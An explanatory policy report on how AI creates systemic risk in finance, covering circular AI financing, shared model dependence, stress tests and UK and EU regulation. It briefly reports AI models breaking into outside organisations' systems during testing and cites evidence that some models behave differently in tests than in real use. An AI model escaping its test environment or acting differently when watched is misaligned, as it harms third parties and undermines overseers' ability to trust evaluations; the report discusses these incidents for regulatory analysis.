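The October survey supports this. Of the firms that completed it, 80 per cent used agents to support decisions that people controlled and 46 per cent had agents that could act within set limits, but only 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin reports that, even counting planned uses, fewer than one firm in ten expected agents to carry out trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

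However, the FPC's March finding concerned how financial firms use AI. A bank that uses no AI could still suffer if criminals used an AI model to attack its payment supplier, or if investors lost confidence in AI companies. The authorities became more concerned about both risks during the year, which does not contradict the March finding.

After models from OpenAI and other companies broke into outside systems during tests, the FPC said the incidents reinforced its calls for firms to prepare, according to LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns*. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* cited recent incidents as further evidence that individual agents and the interactions between them are hard to control. It also pointed to firms' growing dependence on common providers.

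#### How AI companies finance one another

The November report described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and said this made stress more likely to spread from one area to another. Financing is circular when, for example, a technology company invests in an AI company that then buys the technology company's products.

Suppose a chipmaker invests £10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker's sales rise by £10 billion, although no money has come from outside the two companies. A property company then borrows £20 billion to build a data centre, counting on rent from the AI company. If the AI company attracts too few paying customers and fails, the chipmaker loses its investment and a large buyer, and the property company loses the rent it needed to repay its lenders. An investor who had spread money across all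 three companies would lose on all of them at once.

AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, an index of American shares, up from a quarter in 2022. Companies in the index make up about half the value of the world's stock markets, so the AI companies in it account for roughly a quarter of that value. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, five of the biggest builders of data centres, owed only 3 per cent of the outstanding dollar bonds of American companies with good credit ratings at the end of 2025, but issued more than 15 per cent of the new ones in roughly the first four months of 2026. By November, the companies building AI data centres were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt that year, according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

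Much of the debt runs for more than ten years, but a data centre can lose value sooner if it cannot support the latest chips. Lenders would then have less to sell if the borrower defaulted. Companies also increasingly borrow through separate legal entities that do not appear in their main accounts, which makes it hard for a bank to see how much of its lending depends on AI.

In July the Bank estimated how a collapse in confidence might affect the UK. In its scenario, American share prices fall by 45 per cent over six quarters and companies everywhere pay much more to borrow. UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points, with about half of that effect coming from higher borrowing costs and a little over a third from lower share prices. UK banks had withstood more severe scenarios in earlier stress tests.

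On that evidence, a fall in AI shares would be a large loss that the banking system could probably absorb. But the estimate assumes that the markets for British and American government bonds keep working. Hedge funds have borrowed heavily to invest in both shares and government bonds, so losses on AI shares could force them to sell bonds as well. In the pension fund crisis of 2022, forced sales of British government bonds quickly pushed down prices, which led to more forced sales.

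The damage has been contained so far. The main share indices fell by around 4 to 6 per cent in the three months before the November report, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. These falls were too modest to be much of a guide to the effects of a 45 per cent fall.

Four of the five big builders of data centres (all except Meta) belong to groups that the UK Treasury has designated as critical third parties. Investors are therefore lending to the same groups that run banks' computer systems. Most of the five have high credit ratings, and a drop in their share prices would not stop their servers from running. The link between funding and service matters more for smaller AI companies, which often need new investment to keep operating. If one of them supplied a model that many banks used, a loss of investors' confidence could end the service,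 and those banks might have to replace it just as credit was becoming harder to get.

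## What the distinction means for overseeing frontier AI

A regulator can look for risks that come from what a model can do by examining the model and its developer. When a risk comes from how many organisations rely on the model, those organisations hold most of the evidence. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download does not know who runs it, and one that sells access may not know what its customers' customers do with it.

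### What tests of a single model can catch

Suppose twenty banks use the same model to check payments for fraud, and each handles a million payments a day. In tests before release, the model wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of payments, which would be 5,000 a day at each bank. Each bank has enough staff to review 6,000 a day. The developer later updates the model, and the new version wrongly blocks 2 per cent, or 20,000 a day at each bank.

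If only one bank installs the update, it can send the 14,000 cases its staff cannot handle to an outside contractor, which has room for 20,000 a day. If all twenty install it, they have 280,000 cases to send, and the contractor can take about 7 per cent of them. Testing the new version would have revealed the higher error rate but not the backlog, which depends on how many banks use the model and whether they all planned to call the same contractor.

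| What a regulator wants to know | Can tests of one model answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does it help a novice make a biological weapon? | Largely, if the testers have the right expertise |
| Can it break into computer systems? | Largely, for systems like those in the tests |
| How often does it wrongly block payments? | Yes, for the tested version and similar payments |
| Does a rival's model block the same payments? | Only if the testers run both on the same cases |
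| Would many firms' agents all sell at once? | No, this needs a simulation with many agents |
| Who relies on it, and how soon could they replace it? | No |

For weapons and hacking, there is no good substitute for testing the model, because by the time anyone could observe the harm it would be too late to prevent it. But Breeden (2026), in the 30 June speech *Agents of change*, cited evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. Tests can also cause harm, as they did in 2026 when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems.

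### Whom to oversee and what to measure

Rules based on capability cover the leading developers, while rules based on dependence would cover any provider that users cannot replace in time, which may be a small company or the maker of an old model. The table shows three imaginary entries in a register of banks' AI use.

| Model and task | Banks relying on it | How long they can manage without it | How long a switch takes |
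|---|---|---|---|
| The most capable model, for drafting reports | 35 | Two weeks | One day |
| A three-year-old model, for checking payments | 12 | Four hours | Three months |
| A mid-range model, for answering customers | 20 | Two days | One day, but rivals have room for only five banks |

The most capable model has the most users, but its failure would matter least. If the three-year-old model failed, twelve banks would be unable to check payments for about three months. The customer-service model looks safe to each bank that uses it, because switching takes less time than the bank can go without the service. But if all twenty banks had to switch at once, the alternatives would have no capacity for fifteen of them. A regulator therefore needs to know how many users a model has, how long they can go without it, how long switching takes and how much spare capacity the alternatives have.

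A regulator also needs to know whether the alternatives to a model fail in the same way, since rival companies' models often share mistakes. It could run competing models on the same cases to measure the overlap, and ask whether the models run on the same cloud service.

Much of this information does not exist yet. In a warning adopted on 25 June, the European Systemic Risk Board (2026) noted that even a single institution can struggle to work out where it uses AI, because AI is in its customer services, internal agents, business processes and links with other companies. A bank that buys a fraud-detection tool may not know which model the tool runs on.

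A complete register would also be valuable to criminals. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) notes that attackers can use AI to map a firm's dependencies and find single points of failure. Attackers who obtained a central register would already have much of that information, so regulators would have to protect it carefully and publish only totals.

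### Stress tests, fallbacks and staged updates

In the fraud example, each bank could pass its own stress test by naming the contractor as its fallback. Only a joint test would reveal that they had all named the same one. Breeden wants authorities to treat simultaneous disruption at several firms as more likely than they have so far, and to improve the tools for testing its effects in advance. The European Supervisory Authorities similarly warn that firms often design their continuity plans for the failure of a single system.

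Breeden also asked whether regulated firms need better ways to recover their core systems, and gave three possibilities. One institution could take over another's basic functions, as under Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, which began in 2022. Key firms could keep completely separate backup systems, or they could prepare to rebuild damaged systems quickly from bare hardware.

These fallbacks would not all work equally well against a shared failure. Suppose there are eleven banks of the same size, each able to take on 10 per cent more work. If one fails, the other ten can take over all its work. If six fail because they use the same model, the other five can take over only half of one bank's work. Help from other banks is therefore a good fallback when one bank fails, but when banks depend on the same model, each needs a separate system to fall back on.

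Form3, the payments company that the UK designated in November, runs its services on several cloud providers at once so that payments can continue when one has trouble, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. This would not protect customers from a fault in Form3's own software, which would be present in every cloud.

Releasing updates in stages can limit how many firms a faulty one reaches. Suppose a hundred firms use a model, and each update has a 1 per cent chance of a fault that causes an outage at every firm that installs it. If five firms install each update a day before the rest, and this reveals 80 per cent of faults in time to protect the others, a faulty update causes outages at an average of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 100 = 24 firms instead of 100. Staging therefore prevents an average of 0.01 × 76 = 0.76 firm outages per update.

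The calculation changes if the update fixes a security flaw, because staging leaves 95 firms exposed for an extra day. If a break-in does as much damage as an outage, staging is worthwhile only while each waiting firm's chance of a break-in that day is below 0.8 per cent (0.76 / 95). The European Systemic Risk Board warned that AI can now produce a working attack in minutes or hours, when experts used to need days or weeks. Attackers can also study a published update to find the flaw it fixes.

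The board said that if too many critical repairs arrive at once, banks must either leave flaws open or test the repairs less thoroughly and risk an outage. CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*, a Reuters report of 2 December, quotes Denis Beau of the Bank of France as suggesting that regulators might eventually set deadlines for installing security updates. Deadlines would shorten firms' exposure but leave less time to test updates. Staging therefore suits routine changes to a model, while urgent repairs need fast automated tests and a way to undo the update if it fails.

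### The UK relies on existing regulators

The UK has no general AI statute and no legal category like the EU AI Act's category of models with systemic risk. Regulators apply their existing rules to AI in their own sectors, and the AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with developers. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced, would base the selection of critical suppliers in other sectors on what depends on them, regardless of what their models can do.

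In finance, MPs and regulators have disagreed about whether the existing rules are enough. The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, published its report on 20 January 2026. It had received 84 written submissions, as well as letters from six large AI and cloud companies, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). The committee accused the regulators of a "wait and see" approach and made three main recommendations:

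- The Bank of England and the FCA should run stress tests specifically about AI.
- The Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026.
- The FCA should explain by the same date how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and how well senior managers must understand the systems they oversee. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) describes this request.

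The committee can press the authorities for answers but cannot give them orders. In the Bank's reply of 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the "wait and see" label. The reply listed the Bank's surveys and its meetings with banks and insurers, and noted that the PRA had made AI a supervisory priority for the year. An industry taskforce that the Bank supports had also published two scenarios of attacks using AI for firms to rehearse.

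The Bank agreed with the committee about the value of stress tests. It was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests, but did not promise a separate AI test. Breeden confirmed that an AI provider could be designated if the failure of its services would put financial stability at risk. The Treasury told the committee that it was still gathering evidence about possible designations, according to a summary of its reply in Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

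The Bank had done more than the committee's label implied. But much of the work it listed was research and discussion, and the Treasury had still not designated anyone more than a year after the regime began. The nine later designations met about half of the committee's request, because they covered the largest cloud companies but no company that specialises in AI.

In May, *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* warned that frontier models could already do more in cyber-security than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. The Bank of England, FCA and HM Treasury told financial firms to make sure their boards understood the risk, repair flaws faster, keep track of outside software and prepare to recover from a cyber-attack. They said they were not introducing new expectations.

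All of these actions are for individual firms. They would make a shared failure less likely, but no firm acting alone could tell how many others would fail with it. Breeden dealt with this problem more directly in her speech the following month, describing firms' own defences as "essential, but not enough". The week before, Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, had said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026) that the FCA was also putting more emphasis on risks across the whole system.

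#### Breeden's case for rules on agents

The existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses, but Breeden argued that regulators had not designed them for autonomous agents. In trading, a firm can test its own agent without discovering that other firms' agents will respond to the same signal in the same way. Breeden asked whether developers could build public policy goals into agents' objectives, and whether markets need a switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty models caused a meltdown.

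A market-wide switch would be a remedy for a spreading loss, because no firm could provide it alone and it could work even if every agent had passed its own tests. But investors who needed cash while trading was halted would be unable to sell.

Agents that shop and pay for people raise more ordinary legal problems. Suppose a customer asks an agent to book a holiday for under £2,000, and it buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong week. Somebody has to decide whether the customer authorised the payment, and whether the customer, the bank or the agent's developer should bear the loss. Breeden expected these questions to need new regulation or industry standards but proposed no specific rules. The Treasury plans to consult on how payment regulation should adapt.

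The UK can oversee the suppliers its financial firms depend on, but it has no equivalent of the duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act. If a developer refused to test whether a model could help people develop biological weapons, the financial regulators' powers over critical suppliers would be of little use.

### The EU has rules for models and for suppliers

The European Systemic Risk Board explained in a June 2026 warning how a dangerous capability could become a systemic risk in the financial sense. Attacks using frontier models may reach software or suppliers that many institutions share, disrupt several important services at once and destroy confidence in the financial system. MFSA's *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System* (2026) reports that the board raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June.

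The board considered defensive efforts by single institutions insufficient, and called for a joint response from AI developers, software companies, volunteer maintainers of open-source software, banks and authorities. It also wanted EU countries to have adequate access to new frontier models, because most leading developers are outside the EU. If only some banks could use the best models to look for flaws, attackers might enter the system through the others. But wider access would also give thieves more places to steal a model from.

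In *The ESAs support ESRB warning on systemic cyber risks* (2026), the three European Supervisory Authorities backed the warning, and on 31 July they published their own statement on frontier AI. They regard the AI Act together with DORA, which covers financial firms and their technology suppliers, as a solid foundation. They encourage financial firms to keep a constantly updated inventory of their technology, including AI components, to identify what it depends on, from open-source libraries to cloud providers, and to rehearse the failure of several systems at once. The detailed list of actions gives examples and adds no new requirements, and firms may adapt it to their size and risks.

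The statement does not bind AI developers directly, but Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* predicts that it will affect them through their contracts with banks. Banks will ask developers about their models' limitations, their subcontractors and what happens when a service fails. If a service supports a critical or important function, DORA requires the contract to include further duties, such as taking part in simulated attacks. An advantage of contracts is that they apply before any regulator designates the developer. But a small bank may have little power to insist on good answers, and it will not learn from its contract who else depends on the same model.

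The supervisors have asked designated suppliers how they manage the new risks, and plan to examine the suppliers' preparations in 2027. The supervisors' statement cites the AI Act alongside DORA but does not establish a way for the AI Office, which receives developers' reports on their models, to share what it learns with bank supervisors.

Meanwhile, the Commission has been considering its first formal cases under the AI Act's rules on models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies, possibly that month, over the break-ins during testing. A Commission spokesperson said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

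*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Act exempts some research and that lawyers disagree about how far the act reaches. Bloomberg's sources thought the break-ins might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Reliance on a model did not cause the break-ins, so rules about dependence would not have prevented them. If the act's duties did not cover testing inside a company either, neither set of EU rules would address this danger.

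### Should AI developers be designated?

In early December 2026, neither the EU nor the UK had designated a company that specialises in AI as a critical supplier. Both lists include Google and Microsoft, which sell AI models as well as cloud computing. But UK oversight covers only the services that the authorities consider systemic, so it does not automatically cover a listed company's AI models.

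European officials expect the lists to change. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight of suppliers under DORA, told Reuters that AI companies were interested in joining the regime and would probably meet the criteria in future, but he gave no timetable. Francesco Mazzaferro, head of the European Systemic Risk Board's secretariat, linked AI companies' eligibility to wider use of AI by financial institutions. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected a designation "sooner rather than later".

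The UK Treasury Committee welcomed the July designations but said that, as financial firms used AI more, the government might need to designate specific AI companies, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

Regulators could designate an AI developer when large banks depend on its models for urgent work and cannot quickly replace them, instead of looking at its fame or number of customers. The case for designation is strong if twelve large banks need a model to release payments and none can replace it within a day. Thirty banks that use a model to draft reports can wait out an outage, so wide use alone is not a good reason to designate its developer.

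Designation would also give supervisors only a narrow role. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* explains that designation is not authorisation, and that oversight is limited to the resilience of services to UK financial firms. Supervisors could ask a developer how it tests updates, how quickly it could restore a service and how much notice it gives before retiring an old model, but they would not decide whether the model was safe to release. AI companies may want designation partly because banks could mistake it for approval. Respondents to the UK consultation had already raised this danger about other suppliers.

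Regulators may also find it hard to enforce changes at companies based abroad. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts about how much control EU regulators have over American cloud providers, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. Regulators would have the same problem with OpenAI and Anthropic. A subsidiary in Dublin could answer a supervisor's questions, but the people who could fix the model might all work in California.

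### Objections to rules based on dependence

A financial regulator cannot protect hospitals or power grids. Suppose ten banks, two hundred hospitals and fifteen electricity networks rely on one model. The financial regulator sees ten users and may reasonably decide that the model is not systemic for finance, while nobody counts all 225 users. A failure in another sector can also harm finance, which is why Breeden wants energy and telecoms companies to repair their software quickly.

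Each sector could collect the same basic facts, and one body could combine them. In the EU this could be the AI Office, since the number of registered business users is already a factor in designating a model under the AI Act. The Office would also need to know what those users do with the model. The UK's AI Security Institute has relevant expertise, but Parliament would probably have to give it, or another body, the power to demand the information.

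The timing of designation is harder to fix. Suppose five financial firms rely on a model for urgent payments, and that number doubles every six months. Regulators start the designation process when it reaches ten. The UK process takes about six months, so twenty firms rely on the model when the designation takes effect. Regulators plan to spend the next year learning about a new supplier, and by the end of that year the number has reached eighty.

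Duties on users can start earlier. A regulator could require any bank to show that it has a working fallback before giving a model an important task, even if few other banks use that model. Many firms may adopt better models at about the same time, so this rule should be in place before then.

Forcing firms to use different models could also make their services worse. Suppose each of the twenty banks in the earlier example handles a million payments a day, and the best model wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of payments while the second-best blocks 0.7 per cent. If a regulator makes ten of the banks use the second-best model, together they wrongly block another 20,000 payments a day. If each of those costs £10, the total is £73 million a year.

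Suppose a shared failure has a 1 in 50 chance of happening each year and would cost £2 billion. The expected loss is £40 million a year, so forced diversity would cost more than it saved even if it prevented the whole loss. If every bank could keep the second-best model ready as a backup for £1 million a year, the total cost would be £20 million a year, which would be worthwhile if it prevented more than half of the expected loss. Forced diversity might be worthwhile if the failure were more likely or more expensive, but a tested backup seems the better place to start.

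The strongest objection to rules about dependence is that they would not stop somebody from using a model to make a chemical weapon. The attacker needs only one model, once, regardless of how many banks use it. A rule that applied only after there was evidence of spread would be useless here. This objection defeats any proposal to replace the AI Act's model duties with rules about dependence, but not a proposal to have both.

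### What reform could look like

The main proposals deal with different parts of the problem and could mostly work together.

| Proposal | What it would change | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker and colleagues: define systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models, and set the threshold for extra duties separately | Developers with those duties would have to assess more kinds of harm | They still might not know who relies on their models |
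| Designate AI developers as critical suppliers | Supervisors could examine whether their services would keep running | Other sectors, and dangerous capabilities |
| Breeden's questions about recovery systems and market-wide limits | Less harm when many firms fail together | Most of the details, including who pays |
| Beau's suggestion of deadlines for security updates | Known flaws would stay open for less time | A greater risk of faulty updates |

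Under Hacker and colleagues' proposal, the developer of a frontier model could no longer leave a harm such as wrong medical answers out of its assessment just because older models cause it as often. Lawmakers could still limit the extra duties to a few developers, but would have to defend that limit openly.

In its warning, the European Systemic Risk Board already defines systemic risk separately from how advanced a model is. It uses "systemic risk" to mean a risk to the financial system, and defines the frontier models it is concerned about as advanced general-purpose models that can materially affect cyber operations.

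The broader definition that Hacker and colleagues propose could become too vague to guide anybody, a fault they find in existing digital law. It would also not produce a register or a fallback. A developer can assess how often its model gives wrong answers, but it cannot tell from its own records how many hospitals would have to close a ward if the model stopped.

It therefore makes sense to keep two separate tests, one for what a model can do and one for who depends on it:

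| | Few users depend on it, or they can switch in time | Many users depend on it and cannot switch in time |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous capabilities** | Testing, safeguards and security for the model | Both kinds of rule |
| **Ordinary capabilities** | Ordinary duties only | Registers, joint stress tests and fallbacks |

Two sets of rules would bring some duplication. If the EU designated OpenAI under DORA, the company would answer to financial supervisors as well as to the Commission under the AI Act and, for ChatGPT's search function, the Digital Services Act. One incident might then require several reports. The authorities could reduce the burden by accepting a common form, but they would still need different expertise to judge what information a model can provide about pathogens and whether a bank could make payments without the model.

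They would also need to share information, because a remedy for one kind of risk can cause the other. Suppose the AI Office discovers that a model gives effective help with biological weapons, and the Commission considers withdrawing it from the market. Twelve large banks use the same model to check payments and need three months to replace it. An immediate withdrawal would end the model's help with weapons but could also stop the banks' payments.

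UK regulators already have to consider financial stability before they ban a critical third party. To make a similar judgement about a model, the Commission would need to know that the twelve banks used it before acting. It could then, for example, end public access immediately and let the banks keep a restricted version while they switched to another.
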